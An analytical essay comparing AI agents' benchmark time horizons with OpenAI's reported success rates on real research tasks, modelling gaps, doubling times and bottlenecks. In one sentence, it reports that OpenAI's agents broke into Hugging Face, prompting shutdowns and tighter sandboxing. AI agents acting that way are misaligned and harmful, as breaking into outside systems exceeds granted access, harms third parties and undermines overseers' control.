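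Success varied a lot between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives further success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. It also reports that OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

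According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it announced its model Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it shows how long the tasks are but not how fast their length is growing. Anthropic has not released comparable figures, and it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

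OpenAI's success rate on 2–4 hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. That is a doubling, a gain of 23 percentage points, and a 2.9-fold rise in the odds of success. If the rate grows exponentially, another doubling would bring it to 92% by May 2027. Another 23 points would bring it to 69%, and another 2.9-fold rise in the odds would bring it to 71%. The last two forecasts are nearly the same, although one assumes linear growth and the other assumes exponential growth in the odds. To compare OpenAI's figures with METR's trend, we need to convert the success rates into task lengths.

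### A gap of 33 times

In November 2026, Naam estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI estimate above what the company's data alone would give, because researchers sometimes set ambiguous or impossible tasks and the tools that agents rely on can fail.

He compared these figures with estimates from benchmarks, using the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. The benchmark estimates were roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real tasks, and roughly 6 hours for Google, 41 times as long. The estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

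Some of this gap probably arises because METR and OpenAI estimate human time differently. METR's times are for skilled people who are often new to the code, while a researcher at OpenAI may know it well. When METR compared outside contractors with maintainers, the contractors took 5–18 times as long. If OpenAI's estimates assume an insider, an agent that did equally well in both settings would appear to handle tasks 5–18 times shorter at OpenAI than in METR's tests. That would leave a factor of about 2 to 7 unexplained. Naam accepts that insiders are faster but puts the effect at no more than about tenfold, which leaves at least a factor of three.

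The benchmark figures are uncertain too, because Naam derived them from ECI scores instead of measuring how long a task each model could complete. If the rule of thumb overstates the newest models' time horizons by a factor of two, the gap at OpenAI falls from 33 to about 16.

Real work is also harder than the benchmark's tasks in ways that METR itself has listed, and Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every benchmark task, no task involves other AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

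Tasks can be unrealistically easy and still show how fast AI is improving. METR's original paper rated its longer tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, though, so they were tidier than most office work.

### A constant gap or a slower trend?

A gap of 33 times sounds enormous, but if it stays constant, it only delays the trend. Let G be the ratio between the task length in tests and the task length in real work. If both double every D months, real work reaches today's test level after

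delay = D × log₂(G)

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. With a doubling time of four months, agents would be able to do at work 20 months from now what they can do in tests today. Google's factor of 41 gives 21 months, and a factor of 100 gives 27.

If real work has a longer doubling time than the tests, the ratio itself grows:

G(t) = G₀ × 2^(t/D_test − t/D_work)

The table starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI and assumes that the task length in tests doubles every four months. The task length in real work doubles every four months in one case and every eight months in the other.

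| Months from now | Tests | Work, doubling every 4 months | Work, doubling every 8 months | Gap in the slower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 hours | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 33 times |
| 12 | 70 hours | 2.1 hours | 45 minutes | 93 times |
| 24 | 560 hours | 17 hours | 2.1 hours | 260 times |
| 36 | 4,500 hours | 137 hours | 6 hours | 750 times |

In the slower case, AI takes 40 months instead of 20 to perform as well in real work as it does in tests today, and the delay keeps growing. But progress in real work is still exponential, so someone who believes this case can agree with Naam that the charts mislead and still disagree with anyone who expects linear gains.

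Naam argues that the gap is widening. He found that the 80% task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, the widening gap is a more serious objection to the forecasts than the factor of 33, which a few years of fast growth would make up for.

Four months is a very short period for this comparison. Task length would double between June and October if the doubling time were four months, and grow by a factor of 1.4 if it were eight. With only one reading at each end, we could tell these apart only if both were accurate to within about 9%. OpenAI's many sessions should keep random error small, and readings from the months in between help. The bigger worry is anything that changed the results during the period without changing the models' ability.

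OpenAI made at least one such change. On 20 July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments, then restored it with many more restrictions. From 7 August it also required GPT-6 Astra to run in more secure research environments. Agents may have failed more often when their systems had just changed and blocked some of what they used to do. We can't tell from the success rates how large this effect was, or whether it had faded by October.

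### The trend depends on the success rate

OpenAI's published figures cover a longer period, March to October, and allow a rough check on Naam. In METR's formula, the odds of success fall as a power of the task length t:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. Suppose a typical task in the shorter group takes 2.8 hours and one in the longer group takes 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. In March, doubling the length cut the odds from 0.30 to 0.15, so β was 1. In October it cut them from 0.85 to 0.54, so β was about 0.66. Solving for the task length at each success rate gives the following.

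| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data suggest fast growth at a 50% success rate and much slower growth at 80%. OpenAI's version of the ECI rose by about 9.6 points over these seven months, which corresponds to 1.9 doublings of task length under the rule of thumb. The length of real tasks doubled about 1.4 times at 50% success, roughly three-quarters as fast as the benchmarks implied, and only about 0.4 times at 80%.

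The 50% estimate is more trustworthy because it is close to the task lengths OpenAI reported on. The 80% estimate extends the formula from tasks of several hours down to about 15 minutes. Rounding OpenAI's percentages to whole numbers is enough to put the March figure anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure anywhere from 13 to 21, so the 80% task length could have shrunk by a quarter or more than doubled. The 80% estimate also matches Naam's 16 minutes less well than it seems to, because his figure includes an adjustment that this calculation leaves out.

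The 80% figure is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. If one task in five is impossible, perhaps because the researcher left out a necessary file, the success rate can never exceed 80%. If one in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which, with the October slope, shortens the 80% task length by almost two thirds. The same impossible tasks would shorten the 50% task length by only about 30%.

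This is why Naam's adjustment is reasonable in principle, and why a small error in it matters so much. A test maker can remove broken tasks, as METR did when it enlarged its set, but people at work will always assign some. So if the 80% task length barely grows, the cause may be that agents are still unreliable or that a fixed share of requests is impossible to complete.

Many jobs don't need 80% reliability, because the success rate an agent needs depends on how quickly people can catch its mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, and a researcher can check each result in 15 minutes. If she does the failed tasks herself, she spends an average of 1.9 hours per task instead of 3, which saves 38% of her time. She would save nothing if checking took 1.4 hours, and she would lose time if failures also caused damage that she had to repair.

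OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. These are hypothetical choices by people whose employer makes the agents, so they are weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

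### When people change what they delegate

A success rate can also change because people start asking for different things. Suppose researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time. The overall success rate is 52%. If researchers become more ambitious and 70% of their requests are for code, the rate falls to 41%, even though the agents haven't changed.

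OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of the improvement it reports, but they could also hide some improvement. Its September report describes researchers giving agents higher-level and longer tasks as the agents improved. Longer tasks go into a different group, but if tasks of the same length also became harder, the success rates would understate progress. The report also notes that researchers were using agents much more to monitor training runs and provide technical help. Those two kinds of work have the highest success rates in the November figures, so this shift would exaggerate progress.

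Researchers may also delegate the hardest tasks they think an agent can manage. The success rate could then stay flat for years while the agents improved rapidly, because people would keep giving them harder tasks. OpenAI could check for this by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, as METR does with its fixed set of tasks. This would measure the agents' ability, but not how much they contribute to the work people currently need.

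### Work that needs judgement

OpenAI's figures probably leave out much of the work that agents find hardest. Its September analysis counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could identify. It is much easier to tell whether a program ran than whether a research idea was good, so even this sample of real work over-represents tasks with clear answers.

If most of the recent progress comes from training models by trial and error on checkable tasks, agents will improve more slowly at work that requires judgement or takes months to show results. The gap between agents' performance on tests and in real work would then keep growing.

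METR has started to include work judged by people in its tests of AI models. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks. One was to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which can be scored by time, and another used conceptual arguments that people had rated. In METR's November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

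The designs did improve somewhat, however. METR described the best designs from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably somewhat lower than real usefulness.

Two grades a year apart can't show whether the improvement was linear or exponential. The grades only rank the designs, and nobody knows how far "clearly below" is from "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new evaluations and was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended work.

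The update from Kinniment and colleagues therefore shows that models are worse at tasks that need judgement, but it doesn't show whether they are improving more slowly at those tasks.

OpenAI's account of how it built its latest models gives another hint about judgement. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections about two models, so they can show that agents have begun to contribute ideas but not how quickly that contribution is growing.

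### From more code to more software

Even if agents keep getting better at individual tasks, the output of a whole team may grow much less. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads had not risen to match, according to an MIT Sloan article about the study.

Human bottlenecks could produce exactly this pattern. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the time needed to release a piece of software, and everything else (deciding what to build, reviewing, testing) takes as long as before. If coding becomes m times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of

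1 / (1 − s + s/m)

If coding activity rises by 180%, m is 2.8, and s has to be about 36% to produce 30% more releases. This is only an illustration, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding, and 180% is the top of the range the economists found. But 36% is a believable share in a profession where people also spend a lot of time in meetings.

A bottleneck of this kind delays the trend and also limits how far releases can rise. If coding became twice as fast again, releases would be 42% above the original level, and after another doubling, 49%. Even with instant coding, releases could never be more than 56% above that level. Coding speed could keep growing exponentially while the number of releases levelled off, and an observer looking only at releases would conclude that AI progress had stalled.

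The ceiling rises above 56% if AI also speeds up the other work, such as reviewing and testing. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also expects research as a whole to speed up less than one might infer from its figures for agent use and code.

In May, the average researcher at OpenAI ran half an agent-workday per day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous agent work. By October the average was 5.7, so agent use had doubled about every six weeks. Over a similar period, the length of task that agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled only about every five months. Treating use as a measure of capability therefore gives too short a doubling time.

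It also means that slow adoption can't explain OpenAI's results, because the low success rate was measured only on tasks that researchers had already delegated. Slow adoption better explains a weak effect on the wider economy, where many firms have barely started to use agents. AI could improve exponentially for years without a noticeable effect on economic output, which could then rise suddenly when firms reorganise their work around AI.

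Forecasts based on tests would be most threatened if the tests favor tasks that are easy to check, because AI's ability to do real work could then grow at a permanently lower rate. Different ways of timing people would produce a constant gap, which growth could close in under two years. Changes in which tasks people delegate could hide a fast trend or create a false one. A company could start to separate these explanations by keeping a fixed sample of its researchers' requests, including some without clear answers, and having the same experts judge every new model's work on them. It would then publish the results at both 50% and 80% success.
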